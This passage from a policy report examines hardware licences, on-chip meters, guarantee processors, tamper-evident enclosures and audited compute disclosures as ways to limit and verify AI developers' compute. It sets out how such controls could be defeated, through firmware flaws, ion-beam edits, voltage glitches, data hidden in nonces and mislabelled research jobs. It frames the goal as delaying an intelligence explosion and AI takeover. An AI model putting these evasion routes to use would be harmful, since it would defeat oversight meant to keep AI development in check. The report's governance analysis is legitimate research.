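This would make false alarms disruptive. O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare ones could cause trouble in a cluster of thousands of chips. If each chip in the example had one false alarm every ten years, the cluster would have almost three a day, and each could interrupt a training run. A developer would reasonably want its credit back, so the issuer would need a quick way to tell a fault from an attack.

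However accurate the meter is, the licence fails if the chip doesn't stop when its credit runs out. Petrie recommends tying the check of usage against credit to frequent operations that are difficult to disable. He has no general answer for how to protect the halting mechanism itself, because that depends on how the chipmaker builds it.

Old firmware is a further weakness, because secure boot would accept a version that predates the licences as the chipmaker's signature on it is still valid. Rollback protection prevents this with a counter that records the oldest acceptable version and can only go up. The developer raises the counter when it installs the new firmware, and the chip confirms this through attestation.

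The chipmaker would have to raise the counter again after each security flaw, because a developer could keep exploiting the flaw for as long as its chip ran the faulty version. An issuer could refuse new licences to chips that hadn't installed the repair. This would work if the flaw left the meter intact, but a developer that could switch off the meter wouldn't need new licences.

Rohlf (2024) focuses on such flaws in his critique of the RAND and CNAS proposals. He accepts that firmware is much cheaper and more flexible than dedicated circuits, but expects it to have the same kinds of mistakes as other software. A state could extract the firmware, search it for weaknesses and use one general flaw to defeat every chip. Rohlf wants the effort of an attack to grow at least in proportion to the number of chips. If an attack took a technician two days per chip, the example cluster of 10,000 chips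 would require 20,000 working days. Finding a flaw in the firmware might take a few weeks of research, after which the developer could run the same program on every chip.

Petrie also thinks it is most important to prevent attacks that work cheaply on thousands of chips. He concedes that his design is vulnerable to physical attacks, which later designs try to resist with circuits built into the chip. Al Ramiah and colleagues rate the tamper resistance of licences in firmware as low.

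How much this matters depends on the chip's owner. O'Gara and colleagues use three categories from the CNAS report: owners who spend little on attacks and are very afraid of discovery, owners who spend heavily but want to stay hidden, and owners who don't care about being discovered. A smuggler may belong to the third group, but a large AI developer has more to lose and more likely belongs to one of the first two. Firmware licences combined with unannounced inspections could therefore deter many developers.

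### Stockpiled licences

Petrie's licences do not expire. A developer could run its chips at half load for 90 days, save half of its licences, and use them after the issuer stopped granting more. On the example cluster, it would have 45 days of full use in reserve, which would seriously weaken any attempt to halt training quickly.

To stop developers from building up a large reserve of licences, Petrie proposes that the issuer grant more only after receiving an attestation that the chip has used its previous ones. A developer could still keep the small number needed to avoid interruptions. However, this rule would penalise a developer for saving compute, and it might respond by running chips needlessly, as customers with reserved cloud time may do.

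An expiry date would avoid this incentive, but the chip would need a way to track the date. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock, which keeps calendar time even when the chip is off. A developer could try to slow the clock by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply, so the chip would also need sensors and a reliable battery. An issuer that grants compute for a fixed period would probably have to accept this extra complexity or rely on proof of use.

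### Credit lost when the power goes off

In Petrie's design, a chip that loses power also loses whatever remains of its current licence. The balance isn't stored in permanent memory, and the chip can't reload a licence it has already marked as used. If the chip saved its balance in ordinary flash memory, a developer could copy a full balance, use it up, and then restore the copy.

If a power cut stopped the example cluster halfway through a round of 6.8-day licences, each chip would lose about 82 hours. The total loss would be 817,000 GPU-hours, or nearly 4% of the 90-day allocation, worth $1.6 million at the assumed price of $2 per hour. If a shortage of fuses forced the issuer to use 55-day licences, a power cut halfway through a round could waste 6.6 million GPU-hours, almost a third of the allocation.

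Smaller licences would reduce the loss but use up the fuses faster. A developer could also time planned restarts for the end of a licence, but it would then have a reason to postpone firmware updates that require a restart, including those that repair the meter.

To store the balance, the chip would need memory that keeps its contents without power and that its firmware, but not its owner, can change often. In one design, described by O'Gara and colleagues, the chip would save its count at intervals, such as every hour, because flash memory is slow and wears out with frequent writing. If the power failed, a capacitor, which stores a small amount of electricity, would keep the chip running just long enough to save the latest value. Without a capacitor, the chip could round its usage up each time it restarts. If it rounded up by an hour, the example cluster would lose at most 10,000 GPU-hours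 in a power cut.

A counter that can only go up would be enough to track a chip's remaining credit. As with a postage meter, the chip could store the total credit it has received and the total it has used, and subtract the second from the first to get the balance. The counter would prevent a developer from lowering the total used, so the only way to gain credit would be to raise the total received, which requires a signed licence.

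### The counters already on the H100

RAND's assessment focused more on what existing chips could already do. According to Ansari's summary, it found that the H100 tracks FLOP, instructions, memory accesses, power use, and data moving between chips and to the rest of the server. A chipmaker could add logic that compares these measurements with maximum values in a licence.

Administrators already use such counters to monitor their machines. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) presents four weeks of readings, taken every minute, from a cluster with 208 H100s. A program samples the counters before and after a piece of work, then uses Nvidia's software to calculate what happened in between.

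This is good evidence that the chips can measure themselves during normal work, but it doesn't show that an issuer could trust the readings. O'Gara and colleagues point out that users can control and reset today's performance counters. A meter for licences would need a counter that the developer can't reset and a protected path from it to the part of the chip that signs attestations.

The H100 has part of that protection. According to RAND, it has secure boot, keys that Nvidia burns in during manufacture, and attestations that a protected area of the server's main processor verifies. Nvidia sells these features so that cloud customers can process sensitive data on someone else's machine, which is a different task from restraining the machine's owner. Ansari thinks commercial attestation still falls well short of what a treaty would require, but that the gap is narrowing.

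O'Gara and colleagues expect the added features to raise the price of AI chips by only a small percentage, because the chips are already so expensive, but they give no figures. Kulp and Petrie co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check on their earlier work. Interruptions could easily cost more than the meter. A one-day halt on the example cluster wastes 240,000 GPU-hours, or $480,000 of chip time, even if the developer loses no credit.

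### Slowing down instead of stopping

In RAND's version of offline licensing, a chip drops to 1% of its performance when its licence expires, rather than stopping completely. RAND's report compares this with Intel On Demand, which used licences to control what a processor could do.

At 1% of normal speed, the example cluster would have the capacity of 100 normal chips. This might be enough to save work, run tests and load new licences, but not to keep a popular chatbot online. A large training run would practically stop even if only some of the chips had run out of credit, because the others would have to wait for the slow ones. The issuer would still have to include the slow hours in its accounts, because over 90 days they would add up to the equivalent of 216,000 ordinary GPU-hours.

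O'Gara and colleagues mention a more selective option, in which the chip limits only one function. If the chip slowed only its traffic with other chips, for instance, a training run on thousands of chips would probably slow down more than a chatbot whose model fits in one server. Developers could adapt by using training methods that exchange less data. Researchers also don't yet know how easily someone could get around such limits on current chips.

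### Could the firmware be ready within a year?

Petrie wrote in April 2024 that firmware licences could reach new and existing chips within 12 months in the best case. He roughly estimated three months for a proof of concept and six for a more robust version. He expected a better-protected hardware version to take two to four years. Al Ramiah and colleagues also say "within a year", but they take this from Petrie, so it is not an independent estimate.

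Petrie's estimate assumes that the chip can verify its firmware, prevent a return to old versions and store data that its owner can't change. Nvidia's product brief for one version of the H100 confirms the first two, describing a security component that authenticates the firmware before the chip starts, with rollback protection and the ability to revoke keys. Petrie infers the third from the second, since a chip has to store the number of the oldest acceptable version somewhere safe. This is sensible, but the storage might have room for only a few version numbers, not hundreds of licences. He also couldn't establish from public information whether the chip's attestations already include the version counter.

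Only Nvidia can settle these points or sign firmware that an H100 will accept. An outside team could write a meter but couldn't install it on the chip. Petrie's development times are therefore guesses about work inside a company whose designs he hadn't seen. They also leave little time for the independent review he recommends, including attempts by outside researchers to break the system and rewards for finding flaws.

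Nvidia could load the finished firmware onto new chips in the factory, but owners of existing chips would have to install it themselves and would gain nothing from doing so. Petrie suggests that governments could require the update, or make it a condition for easier export approval of future chips. Chipmakers could also make the update a condition of the warranty. The issuer of a pre-paid allocation could refuse to recognise a developer's new chips until the developer had updated its old ones.

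Delivering the licences looks much easier. The NVIDIA License System already lets customers license Nvidia's software in data centres without an outside connection. A customer can download licences from a website and load them by hand onto a server in its own building. This system doesn't meter the chips' clock cycles, but a similar server could distribute 140,000 small files to the example cluster.

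Petrie's best case didn't happen. In April 2026, two years after his paper, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches and meters on AI chips as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Ansari made an exception for licences that a chipmaker could build on the security features already sold to cloud customers, because he thought these would take engineering rather than fundamental research. That supports Petrie's view that a basic version is feasible, but not his timetable. A chipmaker may also have built a prototype in private.

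Researchers could test some of the design without Nvidia's help. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that, if AI chipmakers won't cooperate, researchers start with FPGAs, which are chips whose circuits a user can rearrange after manufacture. A team could use one to check whether the licence rules work, how the meter behaves during a power cut and how often it raises false alarms. The team would still need Nvidia's help to find out how many spare fuses an H100 has.

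## Metering circuits built into the chip

A developer that finds one flaw in a meter's firmware can exploit it on every chip in a cluster. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small metering circuits into each new chip so that such attacks take more work. Each circuit would check its own licences, keep its own balance and be able to stop part of the chip.

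Each metering circuit in Petrie's design can stop a small but necessary function of the chip, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right depending on the first bit of its address. If some of these functions fail, the chip's results are wrong, so an attacker who wants a working chip has to defeat most of the circuits without damaging the functions they control. The design tries to reverse the usual situation in computer security, where a defender has to stop every attack and an attacker has to succeed only once.

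### From nonce to licence

When the chip powers up, each circuit has an allowance of zero and blocks its function. To increase its allowance, it generates a nonce, in this case a random 128-bit number. A small processor on the chip collects the nonces from all the circuits and sends them to the issuer, probably through the chip's owner. The issuer signs a licence for each nonce and returns it. The circuit then checks that the signature is genuine and that the licence contains its own current nonce. If so, it adds a specified amount to its allowance and lets its function run. Each operation lowers the allowance by one, and at zero the circuit blocks the function again.

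The manufacturer wires the issuer's public key permanently into the circuit, so a developer can't replace it, and the chip stores no secret that someone could steal. Because it uses random nonces, the chip also doesn't need to burn a fuse for every licence, as the firmware design does.

The allowance still disappears when the power goes off. If the example cluster of 10,000 chips received new licences every 12 hours, it would lose at most 120,000 GPU-hours in a power cut, compared with 817,000 halfway through a round of 6.8-day licences. But the chips couldn't restart until the issuer had answered their new nonces. Petrie's calculations assume two licences a day, although he recommends licences that last for days so that a broken connection doesn't stop the chips.

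Petrie designed an off-switch, which works well enough with generous allowances. A pre-paid allocation needs a more exact count, but an adder and a data switch perform different numbers of operations in an hour, and the ratio changes with the program. The first circuit to run out could therefore spoil the chip's results while the others still had credit. An issuer would probably have to set the allowances by testing typical workloads, or have all the circuits count clock cycles instead.

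### The size of the circuits and the signing load

Most of each circuit checks signatures. A compact signature checker needs about 9,000 logic gates. Assuming four transistors per gate, Petrie estimates that the whole circuit needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand circuits would then need fewer than 400 million, or about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

The issuer has to sign a licence for every circuit. Petrie assumes 1,000 circuits on each of a million chips and two licences per circuit per day, which makes 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Over five years, this comes to 3.65 trillion licences (the paper gives 36 trillion, apparently a slip). After that many, the chance that a new nonce matches an old one is about 1 in 10²⁶. The example cluster would need 20 million licences a day, or about 230 a second. Weekly licences would cut the load to a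 fourteenth but delay any shutdown.

The nonces also have to leave the data centre, which could worry a developer that keeps its cluster off the internet. Stolen data can look like random numbers, so a spy could hide it among the nonces. A thousand 16-byte nonces take up 16 kilobytes per chip, so the example cluster would send out 320 megabytes a day. At that rate, a spy would need more than two years to smuggle out a model with 250 billion parameters, stored in one byte each, but could smuggle out a file of training code in a day.

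Having so many circuits makes the chip harder to attack but adds parts that can break. The example cluster would have 10 million circuits, and if one in a million failed each year, about ten chips a year could become unreliable. That is tolerable, but a design mistake would be far worse because it could affect every chip and the manufacturer can't repair a circuit after production. Petrie expects chipmakers to manage this risk with the methods they already use for the many other ready-made circuits in a chip.

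### Attacking one circuit or all of them

An attacker might disable the circuits one by one with a focused ion beam, a tool that can cut and redraw the wiring of a finished chip. But the smallest features of current AI chips are too fine for most such tools to resolve, and Petrie would place the security transistors right beside the ones they control, so that a careless cut breaks both. If each circuit took ten minutes, a chip with 1,000 circuits would take about 167 hours. The example cluster would take 1.7 million hours, or a year's work for more than 800 people. Rohlf wanted this kind of scaling and found it missing in firmware.

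Another attack is to disturb the chip's voltage just as a circuit checks a signature, so that the circuit accepts a false one. Petrie proposes that the circuits check signatures at random times, so that no single disturbance could defeat them all.

A mistake in the circuit's logic would be more dangerous, since all copies would share it. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs in each chip. One replaces the random numbers with a permanent counter, and another replaces public keys with a secret shared with the issuer, in case quantum computers break today's signatures. A third uses no cryptography. It stores 10,000 secret bits, and each monthly licence has to reveal 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years and about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits, and would still have to guess about 25 for each false licence. With a delay of one second per attempt,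 trying all combinations would take about a year.

Ansari doubts that 40,000 transistors per circuit are enough once designers add detectors for voltage attacks and measures to hide what the circuit is calculating. Hiding the calculation matters mainly for the variants that store a secret. Even if the additions tripled the size of every circuit, 10,000 circuits would use only 1.5% of an H100's transistors. Ansari's other objection is harder to answer. Because the circuits are spread across the whole chip, no single protective barrier surrounds them unless the manufacturer also encloses the chip.

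### A second processor to watch the chip

The main alternative is to control the chip with one separate processor. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing each AI chip in a secure enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that sits between the chip and the outside world. This processor can inspect the data and instructions that enter or leave, encrypt outgoing data, sign statements about what the chip has done, and enforce rules such as a limit on use. Researchers call this approach flexHEG, short for "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees".

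The processor would be small and preferably open-source, so that outsiders could check it for hidden functions without seeing the AI chip's design. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could in theory let developers prove facts about their computing with software alone. But IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes such methods as "egregiously expensive" for AI.

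Cycle meters don't show whether 10,000 chips are training one model together or running 10,000 unrelated jobs. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) explains how guarantee processors could show this. The operator first switches off every chip to clear its memory. Each processor then starts counting its chip's FLOP from zero under a new identifier. Whenever the chip sends data, the processor attaches a list of all the chips that could have contributed to that data, with their FLOP counts. The receiving processor adds any new chips to its own list and keeps the higher count for those already there.

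The list prevents double counting. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 FLOP and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. If the chips passed on only a total, B would report 3,000 and A would add its 2,000 again, for a total of 5,000. With a list, A records 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes about 28 bytes, so the list would be about 280 kilobytes for the example cluster and less than 30 megabytes for a million chips.

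This would be useful to an issuer that limits individual training runs as well as total use. A developer might otherwise claim to be training on a fifth of its chips and serving customers with the rest, when all of them were training one model. It might also split a large run into several smaller ones and load the results of each into the next as if they were ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne would have an auditor check incoming data or make the developer wait before using it. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP per run and a wait of three months between runs, they estimate that reaching 10²⁷ FLOP would take at least 30 months.

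### Checking the chip's own figures

The list is accurate only if the count at each chip is accurate. The guarantee processor could get this count from the chip's performance counters, its power use or the instructions it receives. But if the AI chip itself supplies the figures, the developer may be able to falsify them.

Petrie and Aarne's most ambitious remedy is to have the developer's software declare every operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. The guarantee processor would then repeat a random sample of the work and compare the results. That processor would ideally have about 1/192 of the computing power of an Nvidia Blackwell chip. They estimate that the declarations would take 10 kilobytes per second for each chip. On the example cluster, that amounts to 100 megabytes per second, or nearly 800 terabytes over the 90-day allocation, so the processors would have to check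 and summarize the declarations as they arrived.

Software might also recognise from such records whether a chip was adjusting a model's parameters or only running the model. Petrie and Aarne expect simple checks to take about four person-years to develop and more sophisticated ones at least ten. A cruder classifier could use power and traffic patterns without needing declarations, but developers could keep changing a forbidden job until it passed.

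### Slower data and sealed boxes

The computing power needed to encrypt the traffic grows with the amount of data. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations per byte and compare the total with an H100's peak speed.

| Traffic encrypted | Data per second | Computing power needed, as a share of the H100's |
|---|---|---|
| To the wider network | 128 gigabytes | 0.5% |
| Over Nvidia's fast links between chips | 900 gigabytes | 3% |
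| To and from the chip's memory | 3,000 gigabytes | 11% |

Dedicated circuits could do this work without taking time from the AI chip, but they would need space and power. Any delay from metering may matter more than the arithmetic it requires, because thousands of chips often wait for one another's results during training. Ansari points out that nobody has published figures for how much a processor that handles all of a chip's traffic would slow the chip down.

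He also describes the guarantee processor as a single point of failure. An attacker who defeats it controls everything it was guarding, and if it breaks down, it can stop a healthy chip. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and following the majority, which would help with faults and hidden functions but add cost.

Technicians can't repair hardware inside the enclosure because they aren't allowed to open it. While training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware. At the same rate, the example cluster would have about five interruptions a day. Many wouldn't require opening an enclosure, but some would. Operators could include spare chips in each sealed unit, or let an inspector watch the repairs. The enclosure also has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip, and an attacker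 might be able to insert tools through the openings for air or cooling liquid.

### How ready the designs are

Ansari rates 20 ways of governing compute through hardware on a four-point scale. The table shows some that matter for an allocation.

| Rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | Cloud companies' usage records, inspections of data centres, rough estimates from power use |
| Near-term: engineering but no fundamental research | Licences based on the security features in chips already on sale |
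| Requires research and development | FLOP meters on the chip, built-in off-switches, guarantee processors |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties have signed |

He bases his ratings on the most advanced public evidence and takes the more cautious view where sources disagree. The results are inconvenient for an issuer, because the methods that work now can mostly just observe or report, and most methods that could count reliably and stop a chip are years away.

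Ansari cites an estimate from the 2024 CNAS report that leading chip companies would take 18 months to 4 years to develop on-chip meters, and that the chips would take 4 more years to become widespread. If the companies began in early 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for integrated guarantee processors. They allow one to four years to change the leading chip designs, and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to displace the old ones at the frontier. Aarne also co-wrote the CNAS report, so the similarity of the two estimates is only weak evidence that they are right.

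Both estimates depend on developers continuing to buy chips quickly. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips grows about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, the chips in use today would provide less than 4% of the total in four years. If allocations worked and developers bought fewer new chips as a result, the old ones would remain important for longer and the transition to metered chips would slow down.

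### Chips already in use

Existing chips are harder to meter because nobody can add circuits to a finished chip. An issuer would need either new firmware, which would have the same weaknesses as the earlier licence design, or extra hardware around the chip.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to add a modified network card, the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Network cards already handle traffic between servers, often encrypt it, and can read the AI chip's memory. Amazon uses its own network cards with Nvidia's chips, so a company other than Nvidia can supply this part. Petrie and Aarne think a first version could be in use within two to four years if the integration goes smoothly.

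A network card can monitor only some of the traffic, however. In Nvidia's larger systems, 72 chips in a rack exchange data over faster links that bypass the card. To monitor activity within the rack, the card would have to read the chips' memory, and a skilled attacker might falsify those readings on the way. Nvidia's current protection for confidential data also blocks other companies' devices from reading the memory directly, so Nvidia might have to change that protection.

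Software is quicker to introduce than new circuits. A chip's existing security features can sign a record of the programs and data it loads, which an auditor can check later. Ansari wrote that these features didn't yet work across several AI chips. That may be changing, since VentureBeat reports that Nvidia now designs confidential computing into every component of its systems. Signed records can prove what a chip did in one session, but they don't prevent the developer from running other software without a record.

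### Prototypes and funding

Published funding figures suggest that the field is small. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) recommended grants totalling $4.1 million, including $1.2 million for Amodo Design and $461,000 for TamperSec, which makes enclosures. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* offered $2–10 million for prototypes, enclosures that fit existing chips, and attempts to break them. Even if Longview awarded the maximum, the two programmes would total about $14 million. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a full outside effort to build a working flexHEG system would cost $10–100 million.

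Some of the parts exist in early form. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that measures power use in fine detail. A team listed in PL Network's directory says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof hardware that can enforce rules locally. Researchers at the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference presented a way to use commercially available products to destroy an AI chip when a sensor detects tampering. In a job advertisement for TamperSec, jonathan h writes that the company's enclosure prevents even changes of a few nanometres to a chip. These are the developers' own descriptions, and independent attempts to break the devices would be much stronger evidence.

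### Leaving evidence or destroying the chip

A tamper-evident enclosure lets an inspector see that somebody opened it. This may require only seals, cameras and regular checks. A tamper-responsive enclosure also disables the chip during the attack. Its walls might contain a mesh of fine wires, and if a tool broke one, stored electricity would burn out the chip. The sensors need a battery in case someone cuts the power first. A false alarm would destroy an expensive chip.

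Full protection against tampering may not be achievable. As of April 2025, only four devices on sale had the highest rating under the US standard for tamper-resistant cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best current enclosures. The four devices are also much smaller and cooler than a server full of AI chips. Older seals have weaknesses too, but an attacker would have to break thousands without leaving a trace on any of them.

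Random inspections exploit the fact that a developer must alter many chips to gain much compute. Suppose a developer has tampered with 100 of the example cluster's 10,000 chips. An auditor who examines 300 at random and recognises any tampering has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the auditor notices only half of the altered chips examined, the chance is still about 78%. The 100 altered chips provide at most 72,000 GPU-hours a month, or 1% of an instalment. Altering 1,000 chips would provide ten times as much, but an auditor who recognises any tampering would then need to examine only about 30 chips for a 95% chance of finding an altered one.

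If the chance of discovery were 95%, a penalty of a little over $1 billion would deter the developer that valued its lead at $1 billion. At a 10% chance, the penalty would need to be $10 billion. Inspectors would have to visit often, though, because a developer might finish its training run before the next visit and keep the model.

For companies under a working legal system, tamper-evidence with frequent inspections therefore seems the better choice. Companies can hide cheating, as Volkswagen did when dozens of employees helped it cheat on emissions tests, but they have a lot to lose if they are caught. Ansari similarly recommends following nuclear inspectors, who rely on violations leaving evidence. In the short term, he would use the counters in existing chips for cooperative domestic companies and reserve guarantee processors for international agreements.

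Inspections won't deter a government that openly breaks an agreement. Longview Philanthropy thinks that probably nothing can stop such a government from tampering successfully. Tamper-responsive enclosures could still make tampering more expensive by destroying some of the chips the government tries to convert, but governments may refuse hardware that a foreign power could use to shut down their data centres.

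## Dividing a developer's compute between research and customers

In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to safety research. A new team was to use it to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people.

Less than a year later, OpenAI dissolved the team. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said that the team never received close to 20%. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter and let researchers ask for extra chips, but its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests. Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI didn't respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI has since maintained that it upholds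 the commitment.

The dispute is hard to settle because OpenAI never defined how it would count the 20%. According to one of Kahn's sources, the team didn't know whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1–2% for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. On a cluster of 10,000 chips, the team would get 17.5 million GPU-hours in the first year under the first reading, 4.4 million under the second and perhaps 900,000 under the third. The promise also covered only the compute OpenAI had secured "to date", in July 2023. If its fleet then grew fivefold, 20% of the original chips would be 4% of the total. OpenAI also wrote that it expected many teams to contribute, so it could arguably count work done elsewhere in the company toward the 20%.

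OpenAI promised to allocate compute by purpose, but it set no unit, had no meter and published no ledger. A chip meter would have solved only part of the problem, because it doesn't show what the compute is used for. An auditor needs the developer's own records to establish that.

### From job records to a published share

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen proposed a system for keeping and checking such records, which they call verified compute allocation disclosures. The system begins with a database of every job the company runs. Each entry gives the GPU-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the company also records the code, the datasets and any further jobs or AI agents that the job started, so an auditor can trace an experiment launched by an agent back to whoever launched the agent. For inference, the company records the model,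 the amount of text and whether the output feeds into training. It also keeps the conversations, except those of customers whose data it has agreed not to retain.

The company converts the hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents, and then AI models and human reviewers sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training more capable models, experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating and filtering training data, and any internal inference that supports these activities. A project that helps both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities work. The company also estimates how much compute sat idle, for example in spare chips or in racks installed but not yet in use.

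The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, its conversion ratios, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve. It also describes around 30 of the projects it classified as non-capabilities work, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute classified this way actually went to capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time. If only 2% did, the chance would fall to 45%. Readers would still have to recognise the misclassified project from the company's own description.

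A third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), the auditor has to confirm both that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company isn't using other compute the auditor can't see.

Dean and Larsen want false disclosures to have legal consequences. Companies could first include the figures in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, and later move them to financial reports or another channel with real liability. A chief executive who might be liable for a wrong figure has a strong reason to check it before publishing, a reason OpenAI's leaders lacked in 2023. Liability wouldn't stop a determined executive from lying, or staff from misleading their own leadership.

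### Where the compute goes in the sample disclosure

Dean and Larsen's sample disclosure is for a company that doesn't limit its research. They also show how the company's division of compute might look if it moved most of its research compute to other uses.

| Use | No limit | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
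| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D, such as safety research | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows make up the company's capabilities compute, which falls from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen give the 20% and the 19%, and the 1% is the difference. On the example cluster of 10,000 chips, capabilities compute would fall from 2.2 million GPU-hours to about 670,000 every two weeks. The 4% for non-capabilities R&D would also settle an argument like the one over OpenAI's promise. A company that had committed a fifth of its current compute to safety research could hardly claim to have kept its word, even if it counted the compute used by its misuse classifiers.

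The row for customer work that feeds into training closes a loophole. Suppose a developer offers programmers a cheap coding assistant, keeps the answers that passed the programmers' tests and trains its next model on them. The GPU-hours served customers, but they also produced training data that the developer would otherwise have had to generate separately. If these hours counted as customer work, a developer could move much of its data generation into a popular product and stay under almost any cap on research. Dean and Larsen therefore count them as capabilities compute, even if the developer paraphrases the answers before training on them.

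### The 15% cap and the one-year delay

The second column totals 20% for capabilities, but Dean and Larsen use a stricter cap of 15%, starting in January 2027, for their main estimate. They roughly estimate that this cap would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build ever more capable successors, by a year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to agree on more lasting rules. They also stress that they published quickly and aren't very confident in any single detail.

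Any such estimate depends heavily on how soon AI systems take over AI research and how much they speed it up. Larsen and Dean published the proposal on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and in August the group described its assumptions for a similar calculation. In its *How to pace the US frontier*, the limits begin when AI can fully automate software engineering, which the team's median forecasts place between 2027 and 2030. The calculation uses the median parameters of two of the group's forecasters and assumes that safety research would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% of the company's compute directly on capabilities.

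A simpler calculation gives a similar delay. Reducing capabilities compute from 66% to 15% of the developer's total divides it by 4.4. If the total doubled every six months, as training compute has, capabilities compute would return to its original amount after about 13 months. This calculation ignores better algorithms and automated research, so it only weakly supports the one-year estimate. It does show that any cap set as a percentage permits more research compute as the developer buys more chips.

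### What a 6% error would mean

Dean and Larsen concede that their basic audit isn't strong enough to enforce a slowdown. A company gains little from a false figure if it only has to publish how it divides its compute, but it could gain a lot by mislabelling research if its research compute is capped. They are especially worried about two kinds of evasion because neither requires deliberate deception. Research can move to compute outside the company, and staff under pressure to meet the cap can talk themselves into classifying a borderline project as something other than research.

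They believe that, with additional measures, an auditor could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. They don't specify in their summary of this claim what the 6% is a share of. Over 90 days, the example cluster provides 21.6 million GPU-hours, so a 15% cap allows 3.24 million for capabilities. If the error is 6% of all compute, the developer could use another 1.3 million hours without the auditor noticing, raising its true share to 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. If the error is 6% of capabilities compute, the excess is only about 194,000 hours and the true share is 15.9%.

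In the first case, the cap would still cut the sample company's capabilities compute by two-thirds, which might be enough for a deliberate slowdown, but it would be a poor basis for a pre-paid balance because the possible error exceeds a third of the allocation. Both figures assume that the extra measures work as well as Dean and Larsen expect, which only a trial audit at a real developer could confirm.

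### Minimums instead of a cap

The AI Futures Project's August proposal set minimums instead of a cap. Developers would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish, or donate that 25% to safety nonprofits. This leaves at most 5% for everything else. If the published safety research advances capabilities as much as the group assumes, the combined effect of that research and the remaining 5% is equivalent to 10% of compute, so the August limits are somewhat stricter than the November cap.

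Minimums are easier to check from records than a cap on capabilities research, because the auditor only has to confirm that a job served a real outside customer or that the company published the results. To enforce a cap, the auditor must make sure that none of the work labelled as something else is really capabilities research.

Publication also gives the developer a reason to comply. A company that used its safety compute for capabilities research would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its competitors. But the same rule would make companies reluctant to use their best code and algorithms in safety experiments, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a minimum of around 5%, low enough to be harmless if a company misused all of it. Companies would publish their results by default but could withhold some code, such as any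 that reveals a model's architecture. Regulators would adjust these rules until they produced safety research without advancing capabilities too much, and then raise the minimum to 25%.

A friendly company could help a developer get around the customer minimum by buying inference as a customer, using it to generate training data and selling the data back. The AI Futures Project would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customer data. A developer without enough customers could meet a 70% minimum only by leaving research chips idle. The proposal would also need a rule for chips that are idle for other reasons. In the sample disclosure, they account for 7% of compute, more than the 5% left over after the two minimums, so a regulator would probably have to calculate the shares from compute in use.

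The group's simplest option is a customer minimum of 100%, which would amount to a pause in training. It is easy to enforce because it allows no training, but developers could generate large amounts of data before it took effect and train on it afterwards.

### Why the same job can be research or service

Research jobs are especially hard to distinguish from customer jobs in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. The model might write 64 solutions to one programming problem before the developer trains it on those that worked. The chips do much the same work when 64 customers ask for help with their code, so the first job counts as research only because of how the developer uses the answers afterwards.

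A developer could also serve customers in January and decide to train on their conversations in June, after publishing its January disclosure. If the developer has agreed to delete a customer's conversations, nobody can train on them afterward, but an auditor can't read them either, so a research team posing as such a customer would be hard to catch.

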